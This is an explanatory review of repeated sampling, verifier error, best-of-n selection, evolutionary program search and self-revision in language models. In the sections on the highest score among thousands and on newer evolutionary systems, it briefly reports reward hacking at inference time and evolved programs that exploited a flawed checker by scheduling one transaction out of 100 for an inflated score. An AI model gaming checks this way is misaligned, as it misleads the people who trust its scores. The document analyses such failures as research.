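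Bradley Brown tested two ways to forecast coverage at 10,000 attempts from 1,000 attempts per problem. Sorting the problems into a few difficulty levels gave an average error of 22.6%. Fitting the curve exp(−a·k^(−b)) reduced this to 2.5%, excluding the Lean proofs. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution of success chances. When a problem had no successes in n attempts, they recorded only that its chance of success was probably below 1/n, and chose a distribution with the right share of problems in that range. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts than fitting a line to the coverage curve.

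Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this method still underestimated coverage at high numbers of attempts, and that straight-line fits sometimes predicted coverage above 100%. Early results can mislead because many moderately hard problems are solved quickly, which hides a smaller group that will take far longer. They fitted the counts of successes and failures directly and gave more attempts to the problems with the fewest successes. With 10,000 attempts in total across a benchmark of 100 to 200 problems, their forecasts came close to the coverage that others had measured with 10,000 attempts at every problem.

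These forecasts assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, so they do not apply to iteration. They also predict how many problems a model will solve much better than whether it will solve a particular one. If 100 attempts at an open problem have all failed, p is probably below 3%, but it could be 1% or one in a billion.

### Problems that stay unsolved

When p is zero, more attempts don't help, so coverage can never exceed the share of problems with some chance of success. Every Pythia model scored zero on CodeContests after 10,000 attempts per problem, possibly because their training data contained little code. Even very similar tasks can differ in whether a model has any chance of success. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested a small reasoning model on arithmetic in base 7. With 32 attempts, coverage rose from 8% to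 98% on three-digit additions but stayed at zero on multiplications with seven or more digits.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) covers a stronger model on much harder problems, drawn from the first three of the benchmark's four difficulty tiers. GPT-5 solved 29% of 290 mathematics problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. With the first doubling of the number of runs, it solved about 8% of the remaining problems, but with the last doubling it solved only about 2.5%. Under a pure power law, this proportion would have been the same for every doubling. Epoch AI then had GPT-5 try ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each, and it solved none of them.

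This looks like the flattening that Naam predicts, though it does not prove that the problems were impossible for GPT-5. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem that takes ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Each attempt then has about a one in a thousand chance of solving the problem, and 709 attempts would have about a 50% chance of solving it at least once. But better models have raised FrontierMath scores more than another 100 attempts by GPT-5 did, as GPT-6 Astra's score on the hardest tier shows.

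*MOOSE-Star* (2026) describes a similar pattern in scientific discovery. The average success rate per attempt was respectable because some cases were easy, but brute-force sampling could not solve many of the others. Each attempt had to get two things right, so it rarely succeeded if either was unlikely. If each part has a one in a thousand chance and the two are independent, a full solution takes about a million attempts on average. A system that can recognize when each part is right needs only about two thousand, a thousand for each part. Checking intermediate steps can therefore help far more than making additional complete attempts.

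Errors in the benchmark cause some failures. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the larger Llama 3 model solved all but one of the GSM8K problems, and the official answer to that one was wrong. FrontierMath also had errors. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier rose from about 35% to 72.5% after Epoch AI corrected the benchmark.

### Right answers by guessing

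Many answers in the MATH benchmark are small whole numbers, so a system with 1,000 attempts could do well without understanding the questions. *Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) tested this by listing the 1,000 most common answers in the benchmark's training set and submitting that list for every problem. The list contained the right answer to 73% of the problems. Ten attempts by the larger Llama 3 model plus 990 answers from the list reached 91%, compared with 97% for 1,000 attempts by the model.

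All of the Pythia models did worse than the list. The researchers also read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model reached the right answer, and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one problem, about how far a cyclist had ridden before meeting a friend, the model multiplied irrelevant numbers, made up an equation, solved it incorrectly and happened to get the correct answer, 5 miles. Pythia-160M's rise to 57% is therefore little evidence of hidden mathematical ability.

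Stronger models are less likely to reach a correct answer by guessing. When Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct Llama 3 solutions to GSM8K problems, over 90% had sound reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) compared older and current models on mathematics questions in several languages, with 64 attempts at each question. Where only one or two attempts reached the right answer, a judge accepted the reasoning in 23% of the older models' correct attempts and 66% of the current models'. Where more than half of the attempts were right, the figures were 74% and 96%. A rare correct answer is thus more likely to be luck, and the correct answers gained by making a very large number of attempts are rare ones.

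Guessing is a much smaller concern for proofs and programs, since nobody can produce a valid Lean proof by working through a list of common answers. Most FrontierMath answers are also hard to guess because they are large numbers or complicated expressions. Gains on these tasks are therefore better evidence that repeated attempts find real solutions, as long as the checker is sound.

### Agents in 2026

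Current agents still benefit from repeated attempts, but by differing amounts. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks in repairing security flaws. The four leading agents were within three points of one another on a single attempt, but the share of tasks they solved at least once in four attempts ranged from 72.8% to 79.2%. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest share of the four because it was the most consistent. It solved 138 tasks every time and another 44 only some of the time, so it gained little from repeated attempts. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest share, solved 132 tasks every time and another 66 some of the time.

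Using different models also helped. Opus 5.5 solved 198 tasks at least once, while Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon together solved 226. Part of that gain may come from having twelve attempts instead of four. But GPT-6 Astra solved 17 tasks that Opus 5.5 never did, and Opus 5.5 solved 33 that GPT-6 Astra never did, so the models have different strengths. Four attempts per task are too few to show whether the power law from the 2024 study still holds for current agents.

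Some 2026 results that look comparable measure something else. *CAM-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's success rate on Lean proofs in applied mathematics rose from 3.0% with one attempt to 11.7% with 32. It labels these figures pass@k, but the attempts were not independent, because the model was repairing its earlier proofs.

Extra attempts also use computation that could go towards making each attempt longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed budget of tokens. Spreading it over several parallel attempts worked best on medical and general-knowledge questions. It worked worst on tasks such as software repair, where an agent changes files and runs programs as it goes, and each new attempt has to redo earlier work. Newer models usually made better use of large budgets, solving harder tasks and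 solving them more reliably. This supports Noam Brown's view that more computation keeps helping, though much of the benefit came from letting a model continue working rather than start again.

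## Picking the right answer when the checker makes mistakes

A system that makes many attempts still has to submit one of them. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that two common ways of choosing, voting and a scoring model, stopped improving after several hundred attempts while coverage kept rising. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used their data to show how large this gap can get. A small Llama 3 model eventually produced a right answer to 98% of a set of MATH problems, but a majority vote among its answers was right on only about 43%.

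### Ways to choose

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, means submitting the final answer that comes up most often. It needs no checker, but it works only when answers can match exactly, as numbers can. Two correct programs or two good reports are almost never identical.

Developers can also train a reward model to score each attempt for best-of-n. In self-checking, the model that produced the answers also checks them for errors. Tests can check programs, and a proof checker such as Lean can check formal proofs.

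When a proof checker picks the answer, the success rate equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, as long as the formal statement captures what people wanted to prove. Any other method can select a wrong answer even when a correct one is among the samples.

### Where voting stops

Taking a vote among more attempts makes a model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier" for this reason. If a model always answers a question with one of two numbers and a single attempt is right 40% of the time, a vote among 11 attempts is right 25% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 2% of the time. If a single attempt were right 60% of the time, the vote among 101 would be right about 98% of the time.

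Voting can pick the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. If 30% of attempts agree on the right answer and the other 70% scatter across dozens of different mistakes, a large vote will nearly always be correct. Voting therefore helps a lot at first. Bay and Yearick show that its accuracy levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is right, which they call the modal ceiling. They find that a few dozen attempts are usually enough to reach it. Accuracy can fall as attempts are added, because a small sample sometimes picks the right answer by luck on problems where a wrong one is more common.

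Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) saw this pattern with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. On 500 MATH problems, a vote among 200 attempts raised the number of right answers from 426 to 460, and a vote among 1,000 left it at 460. On one problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, 124 of 200 attempts gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601. A vote among more attempts would still have picked 1.

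Giving more weight to votes with high scores can still pick a wrong answer. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* describes a problem on which only one of 16 attempts was right. A small scoring model ranked that attempt first, but when the system added up the scores of matching answers, a more common wrong answer had a higher total.

### The resampling limit

A system that tests each attempt separately and submits the first one that passes can submit a right answer even when right answers are rare. How often the submitted answer is right depends on three numbers: p, the share of attempts that are right; t, the share of right attempts that the checker accepts; and f, the checker's false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts.

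A single attempt is both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The chance that the checker accepts it at all is therefore

s = pt + (1 − p)f

If the checker rejects the attempt, the system starts again from the same position. The submitted answer is right if the first attempt is right and accepted, or if the first is rejected and the second is right and accepted, and so on:

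pt + (1 − s)pt + (1 − s)²pt + … = pt / s = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

This limit does not depend on the number of attempts. Iyengar shows that with at most N attempts, the chance of submitting a right answer is the limit multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, so more attempts bring the chance closer to the limit but never above it.

On a hard problem where 1% of attempts are right, a checker that accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones limits accuracy to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about 34%. After 1,000 attempts, coverage is practically 100%, but about two out of three submitted answers are wrong. On an easier problem where half of all attempts are right, the same checker gives a limit of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02), or about 98%. The limit is lower on the hard problem because there are 99 wrong answers for every right one, and the checker accepts about two of them.

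If a second checker has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, both will accept the same wrong answer only 0.04% of the time. This raises the limit on the hard problem to about 96%. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 50 here. The odds on the hard problem start at 1 to 99, rise to 50 to 99 after one acceptance and reach 2,500 to 99 after two.

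A checker that rejects right answers also makes the results worse, even though the system can always try again. If the checker in the first example accepted only half of the right answers, the limit would fall from 34% to 20%, because each extra attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass.

The formula implies that the problems that need the most attempts also need the most accurate checkers. For an accepted answer to be right even half the time, f can't be much larger than p. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a checker that wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand is almost useless.

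### Checkers that share mistakes

The jump from 34% to 96% depends on the two checkers making independent mistakes. If the second checker accepts half of the wrong answers that the first accepts, the two together accept 1% of wrong answers, and the limit on the hard problem is only about 50%.

AI judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 MATH problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Taking a majority vote of more judges can therefore make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose one wrong answer in ten is deceptive enough to fool each judge 70% of the time, while the rest fool nobody. One judge accepts 7% of wrong answers, but a majority of a very large panel accepts all the deceptive ones, which make up 10% of wrong answers. If each judge accepts any right answer 90% of the time, the panel accepts nearly all right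 answers. False acceptances grow by 43% and correct acceptances by only 11%, so an accepted answer is less likely to be right.

In general, extra judges lower the limit exactly when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. Real AI judges lowered the limit on the MATH problems but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *FUSE* (2026), which combines several checkers without labeled answers, points out another difficulty: a checker's reliability can vary from question to question.

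### Weak models and incomplete tests

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Stroebl and colleagues measured the resampling limit on real programs. They used HumanEval, the set of Codex problems from Chen and colleagues, and a similar set called MBPP. Both have extended versions with many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests to determine which accepted programs were right. Most models wrote 200 programs for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem.

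Models that were less accurate on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. The relationship was nearly linear across several families of models. For some of the weaker models, programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so these models could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass. But the formula predicts much of the pattern even if weak and strong models' wrong programs are equally likely to pass, because a lower p alone raises the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Iyengar measured f on three programming benchmarks and found that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass, perhaps because they are closer to being right, though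 stronger models write far fewer of them.

Many of the wrong programs that passed the tests had ordinary bugs. One problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. An accepted program converted decimals to whole numbers, and the original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Another program was correct but too slow on large inputs. Accepted programs with bugs also tended to be less readable than correct ones, and didn't follow the instructions for naming variables as well.

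Deploying a faulty program may do more harm than deploying a correct one would do good. To model this, Stroebl and colleagues awarded one point for a correct program and deducted between zero and eight points for a faulty one that passed the checker. With a deduction of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models whose results they showed, even if computation was free. With a large enough deduction, it was best to make no attempts.

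Later attempts are riskier because the tests usually accept a program for an easy problem early, which leaves mostly hard problems. For a small Llama 3.1 model, Stroebl and colleagues classed 58% of the HumanEval problems as easy and 42% as hard. The model's average success rate was 87% on the easy problems and 13% on the hard ones. The tests accepted every correct program and 25% of the incorrect ones. On these figures, an accepted program is correct 96% of the time if the problem is easy and 37% of the time if it is hard. After two rejections, about 97% of the remaining problems are hard. The third attempt then has a 15% chance of producing a correct program and a 21% chance of producing an incorrect one that the tests accept.

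*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same effect in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted and found more errors among those that had taken more attempts to produce. AI judges underestimated how often this happened.

These results depend on the model and the tests. With extra attempts, the risk grew much more slowly for Code Llama than for the largest Llama 3.1 model tested, and the researchers could not explain why. Much of the harm came from particular problems whose tests were poor, so better tests would raise the limit.

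Adding more tests is not always enough. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined programming tasks that rest on a false premise, with 64 programs to choose from and tests written by a model. On the extended version of HumanEval, going from 5 tests to 30 barely changed how often the system chose a wrong program when a right one was available, and on MBPP it helped only modestly. The paper attributes this to contaminated tests rather than too few tests. If a model bases all its tests on the same misunderstanding of a task, adding more of them repeats the mistake.

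### The highest score among thousands

More attempts at the same problem can lower the chance of submitting a right answer if the system submits the attempt with the highest score, but not if it uses a fixed pass mark. An attempt's score reflects both its quality and the scoring model's error, so the highest-scoring of 10,000 attempts may be exceptionally good, or the model may have overrated it by an exceptionally large amount.

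The strength of this selection has a simple formula. Rank all the answers a model might give by score, and let u be an answer's position from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). For an ordinary attempt, every value of u is equally likely. The best of n attempts falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so the density of the winner's position is n·u^(n−1). To find how far selection has shifted the distribution, average the natural logarithm of this density over the winners:

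∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 1.4 for 10 attempts, 5.9 for 1,000 and 12.8 for a million. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, since tied scores make the divergence smaller. The divergence measures only how strongly the system selects for the score, so a scoring model that ranked answers arbitrarily would produce the same value.

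Some scoring errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores every answer too high by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Errors are dangerous when they put some wrong answers at the very top.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). The mean matters most when n is small, but the standard deviation matters more and more as n grows. If wrong answers have a lower mean but a larger spread, their best score catches up with that of the right answers at about

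n* = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

Suppose a scoring model gives right answers a mean score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A random right answer outscores a random wrong one about 87% of the time, but after about 3,000 attempts the best wrong answer scores as high as the best right one. If the standard deviation of the wrong answers were 2, this would happen after only about seven attempts. The formula for these attempt counts is approximate and ignores how rare right answers are.

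To see whether real scoring models behave this way, Yano and colleagues applied six of them to data from the 2024 study by Brown and colleagues, which includes 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy rose with the number of attempts and then fell. They also tried estimating the score distributions of right and wrong answers from the scores alone and stopping before the predicted decline. This beat ordinary best-of-n with fewer attempts where accuracy would have fallen, but did not improve accuracy where it would have kept rising.

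*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an especially clear decline in accuracy as the number of attempts grew. A scoring model called EurusPRM chose the right answer to 70.0% of grade-school math problems from GSM8K when it had 32 attempts to choose from, 66.3% with 64 and 62.5% with 128. Its accuracy also fell on two of the three other benchmarks.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, stronger selection always helps, always hurts, or switches once between the two. Where it switches depends on the scoring model and the problems, so a number of attempts that is safe in one case can be harmful in another.

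### Better checkers

Zhao and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, self-checking can keep improving long after voting stops improving. In their experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and checked the promising ones 50 times each. In each check, the model rewrote the answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then searched it for errors. When the leading answers had similar scores, the model compared each pair 100 times.

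On 15 AIME problems, the model solved one with a single attempt, four with a vote among 200 attempts and eight with self-checking. At least one of the 200 attempts was right on 11 of the problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, solved seven with a single attempt. On 140 logic puzzles, voting gave 75 right answers and self-checking gave 97. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so a difference of one AIME problem means little, but the improvement on the puzzles is too large to dismiss.

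Self-checking also picked out the one attempt that answered 601. On other AIME problems, the checks accepted about 7% of wrong answers and rejected about 7% of right ones. If those rates had applied here and the system had submitted the first answer to pass, it would have been right only about 6% of the time. Instead, it averaged many checks of each attempt and chose the attempt with the highest score. The attempt that answered 601 scored 98%, and none of the attempts that answered 1 scored above 36%.

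Zhao and colleagues found that the checks became more accurate as the number of answers grew. A larger pool contains more wrong answers that could pass the check, but it also contains more right ones, some with clearer, more rigorous arguments that are easier to confirm. In the terms used by Yano and colleagues, the lead of the best right answers over the best wrong ones was growing. One exception was a set of olympiad questions on which self-checking did slightly worse than voting. Zhao and colleagues attributed this to the format of the questions.

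Models of that period were poor checkers without this careful procedure. On a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from hard cases left over from their experiments, GPT-4o recognized only 31% of the wrong answers as wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 22.5%. The o1-preview model recognized 69%, which suggests that better reasoning also makes a model a better checker.

Developers can also train a model specifically to check solutions. The checker in *AgentV-RL* works through a solution forward from the premises to the conclusion and backward from the conclusion to the conditions of the problem. It can run Python code to confirm calculations. Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples of such checks, then used reinforcement learning on another 50,000. The table gives the share of 500 MATH problems on which each checker chose a right answer.

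| Checker | 32 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM, first version | 38.8% | 36.0% | 33.8% |
| Scoring model with 70 billion parameters | 54.6% | 56.4% | 55.4% |
| Scoring model for individual steps, 7 billion parameters | 65.2% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| The 4-billion-parameter model before training as a checker | 70.0% | 72.6% | 72.4% |
| The same model with training and tools | 73.8% | 76.2% | 79.0% |

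The trained checker beat a scoring model more than 15 times its size by over 23 points. But the small model was already far ahead before the extra training, so much of the gain came from letting it reason before giving a verdict. Training and tools together added another 6.6 points with 128 attempts. On 30 AIME problems, the trained checker reached 53.3%, against 40.0% for the large scoring model. The model that scores individual steps still did better on GSM8K, with 95.4% against 93.3%.

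A checker can also learn from comparing the attempts with one another. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* trained a small network to read the language model's internal representations of all the attempts together. With 64 attempts at problems from another American mathematics contest, this network chose a right answer 58.7% of the time. The best checker that scored attempts separately reached 55.2%, and voting did worst. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial model usually lack.

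Since the best method depends on the problems, the model and the checker, Iyengar suggests measuring the model's and checker's error rates on a small set of problems with known answers before a large run. A planning method based on those measurements came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible split between attempts and checks on seven benchmarks. Every fixed rule that Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one benchmark.

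For many professional tasks, nobody can easily check a whole answer, but it may be possible to check parts of it. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Its system checks single claims, such as which part of the body a scan shows, and uses each result to raise or lower the scores of every answer that depends on the claim. In theory, this can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. If 64 answers covered every combination of six yes-or-no claims, six perfect checks would identify the right one, while testing whole answers one by one would take about 60 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it.

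The method beat a majority vote among 16 answers by only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points on four benchmarks, and the gain on two of them could have been due to chance. The AI judge's verdicts on single claims were often little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the benchmark of expert-level cases, the vote was wrong on 1,333 of 2,000 questions. For 706 of those, none of the 16 answers was right, so even a perfect checker could not have picked a right one.

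## Whether revising after a failure beats starting again

When every attempt is wrong, the system needs new ones, and it can either start from nothing or revise what it already has.

### Ten steps at even odds

Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem in which a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right. If the model is told only whether its finished solution is right, it needs 1,024 full attempts on average, or 10,240 steps. If a checker tests each step as soon as the model writes it, the model can redo only the wrong steps. Each step then takes two tries on average, so the whole solution takes about 20 tries.

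Nearly all of the saving comes from knowing where the failure is, so a check after every step isn't essential. Suppose the model writes all ten steps, a checker points to the first wrong one, and the model keeps everything before it and rewrites the rest. On average, the model goes back once to each of the ten steps, so it writes 10 steps in the first draft and 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 in revisions, for a total of 65.

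The example assumes that a checker can locate failures and that a correct step stays correct whatever happens to the others. Ordinary debugging often comes close to this, because a failing test may point to a single function. In a proof, however, every step may be valid without leading to the result, and then the system has to discard correct work.

The example also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. If it accepts one in ten wrong steps, an accepted step is right about 91% of the time, and all ten are right only 39% of the time. Mediocre feedback along the way is still very valuable if a reliable test catches bad solutions at the end, because the system can then start over and needs only about 47 steps for each correct solution.

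### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

On most open problems, nobody can identify the step that went wrong. Evolutionary search avoids this difficulty by scoring attempts, so a wrong attempt can still be useful if it scores better than earlier ones. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such system, FunSearch.

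One of their problems concerns cap sets. Take a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and choose as many points as possible with no three in a line, where lines that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points. The researchers wrote a short program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns the priorities, starting from one that treated every point alike. Its loop works as follows:

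1. The system keeps a pool of working programs, divided into separate groups called islands.
2. It picks an island at random and two programs from it, favoring high scores and short code.
3. It shows both programs to a language model, the lower-scoring one first, and asks for the next version.
4. It runs the new program and scores it by the size of the cap set. Programs that crash, run too long or break the rules go in the trash, and the others join the island.
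5. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from the best program on a surviving island.

The last step combines revision with starting again, since it clears out lines of work that have stopped improving.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. It took on the order of a million samples from the model, and only four of 140 runs found the set. A related search raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in 20 years. The best upper bound is still 2.756. People helped improve the lower bound by noticing a symmetry in one of the evolved programs and restricting the next search to symmetric solutions.

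FunSearch also improved on standard rules for bin packing, the problem of placing items as they arrive into as few containers as possible. On the largest test, its rule used 0.03% more containers than a theoretical minimum, while the common "best fit" rule used 3.79% more.

FunSearch learned more from partial success than from failure, because it discarded broken programs without telling the model what had gone wrong. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, includes much more feedback in the model's instructions. According to Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, it can also rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, and it needs thousands of model calls where FunSearch used millions. In its usual mode for mathematics, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve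 on the best solution so far, so one slow model call can lead to millions of quick trials.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 open problems, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

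To guide revision, a score has to reflect small improvements. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when small improvements did not lead to a better score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to give partial credit to an unfinished proof.

Setting up the score can also take a lot of human work. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours per problem on average, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev's group included people who already knew the system well and had chosen problems that suited it.

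### Newer systems and simpler rivals

By 2026, AlphaEvolve had moved well beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) credits it with quantum circuits that have a tenth of the error of earlier designs and with a 30% cut in errors when identifying genetic variants. Other systems are simpler. The one in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) keeps a single champion program instead of a pool and makes one model call per iteration. It broke ten records for packing circles at a cost of $28. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that tests hypotheses in sequence and reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 model calls. It compares this with a FunSearch run that needed two million programs, although the problems and models were different.

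None of these records shows that the loop itself is responsible, because the same model might have done as well with independent attempts. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematics problems, using a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, without favoring the best ones, matched or beat it on six.

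How people posed the problem mattered more than the search method. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 with the same budget.

Seeing earlier work helped more in machine-learning competitions, where programs usually need debugging and tuning. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method 24 hours on ten competitions. Independent sampling matched or beat a specialized evolutionary system on only two, while the simple method that reused earlier programs did so on six.

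Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, studied how to divide a budget between more runs and longer runs. They ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks, for 200 iterations per run. On a task about scheduling requests to language models with a tenth of the full budget, one system did best with four runs of 196 iterations and another with 36 runs of 22. The best split also changed from task to task, and nobody yet knows how to predict it without trying many combinations.

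The extra runs also exposed a flaw in a checker. In one task, programs had to schedule 100 transactions as efficiently as possible, but the checker didn't confirm that the schedule included all 100. Two of one system's 40 runs found programs that scheduled only one transaction, and the best of these scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. False acceptances can do more damage when a system revises earlier programs than in independent sampling, because the system builds later programs from those with falsely high scores.

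### Revising without outside feedback

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve run every program they generate and measure the result. Other tasks often have nothing to run, so the only feedback available is the model's own evaluation of its answer.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their answers, list any problems and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The models could often correct a wrong answer, but they could not reliably tell whether an answer was wrong. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the answer key to stop the model from revising once it was right. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

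Newer models do better, especially when they can check an answer against explicit rules. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles that require setting each variable to true or false so that a long formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. When the models reviewed their answers, Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. The gains were much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 34.2% to 35.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

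Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer with the model's first answer, so their results don't show whether a fresh attempt would have helped just as much. In one case, the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns and scored worse than it would have with its original clues.

Whether a second look helps depends partly on how good the first answers were. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a simple formula. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

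(1 − A)·R − A·H

On grade-school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35% of its wrong answers (R) and broke 19% of its right ones (H). Its initial accuracy was only 17.4%, so it had far more wrong answers to repair than right ones to break, and it gained 25.5 percentage points. At the same rates, a model that started at 90% would lose about 14 points. The break-even starting accuracy is R/(R + H), or about 65% here. Revision therefore helps a strong model only if it very rarely breaks right answers.

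Zhang tested 29 open-weight models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on the math problems and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The individual figures need some caution because, as Zhang warns, cut-off reasoning and the way a program extracts the final answer can change the results. Llama-3.1-8B's starting score of 17.4% on easy math is suspiciously low.

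### Dividing the budget

A fresh attempt also uses computation, so a fair test gives revision and resampling the same amount. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, with a model they had trained to revise. Each training example contained up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. No example showed a right answer being revised, and the model turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones. The researchers therefore used a scoring model or a vote to choose an answer from the whole sequence, rather than always submitting the last revision.

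With this safeguard, revising in sequence narrowly beat making the same number of independent attempts. With 128 answers per question, the system did best on easy questions by only revising, and on hard questions by mixing revisions with fresh starts. The first answer to an easy question often needs only a small repair, but the first approach to a hard one may be wrong altogether. By choosing the mixture according to difficulty, the system could beat best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example 64 answers instead of 256.

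In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), voting among a reasoning model's independent attempts beat asking the model to answer again or to find and fix its mistakes. The study tested models on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME.

*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that stops revising a solution once the model leaves it unchanged. The system starts with four solutions and asks the model to correct each one, or to copy it exactly if nothing is wrong. This step involves no randomness, so asking again after an exact copy would only produce the same text. The system keeps that solution's answer as one vote and starts a fresh solution in its place. When the budget runs out, it submits the most common answer.

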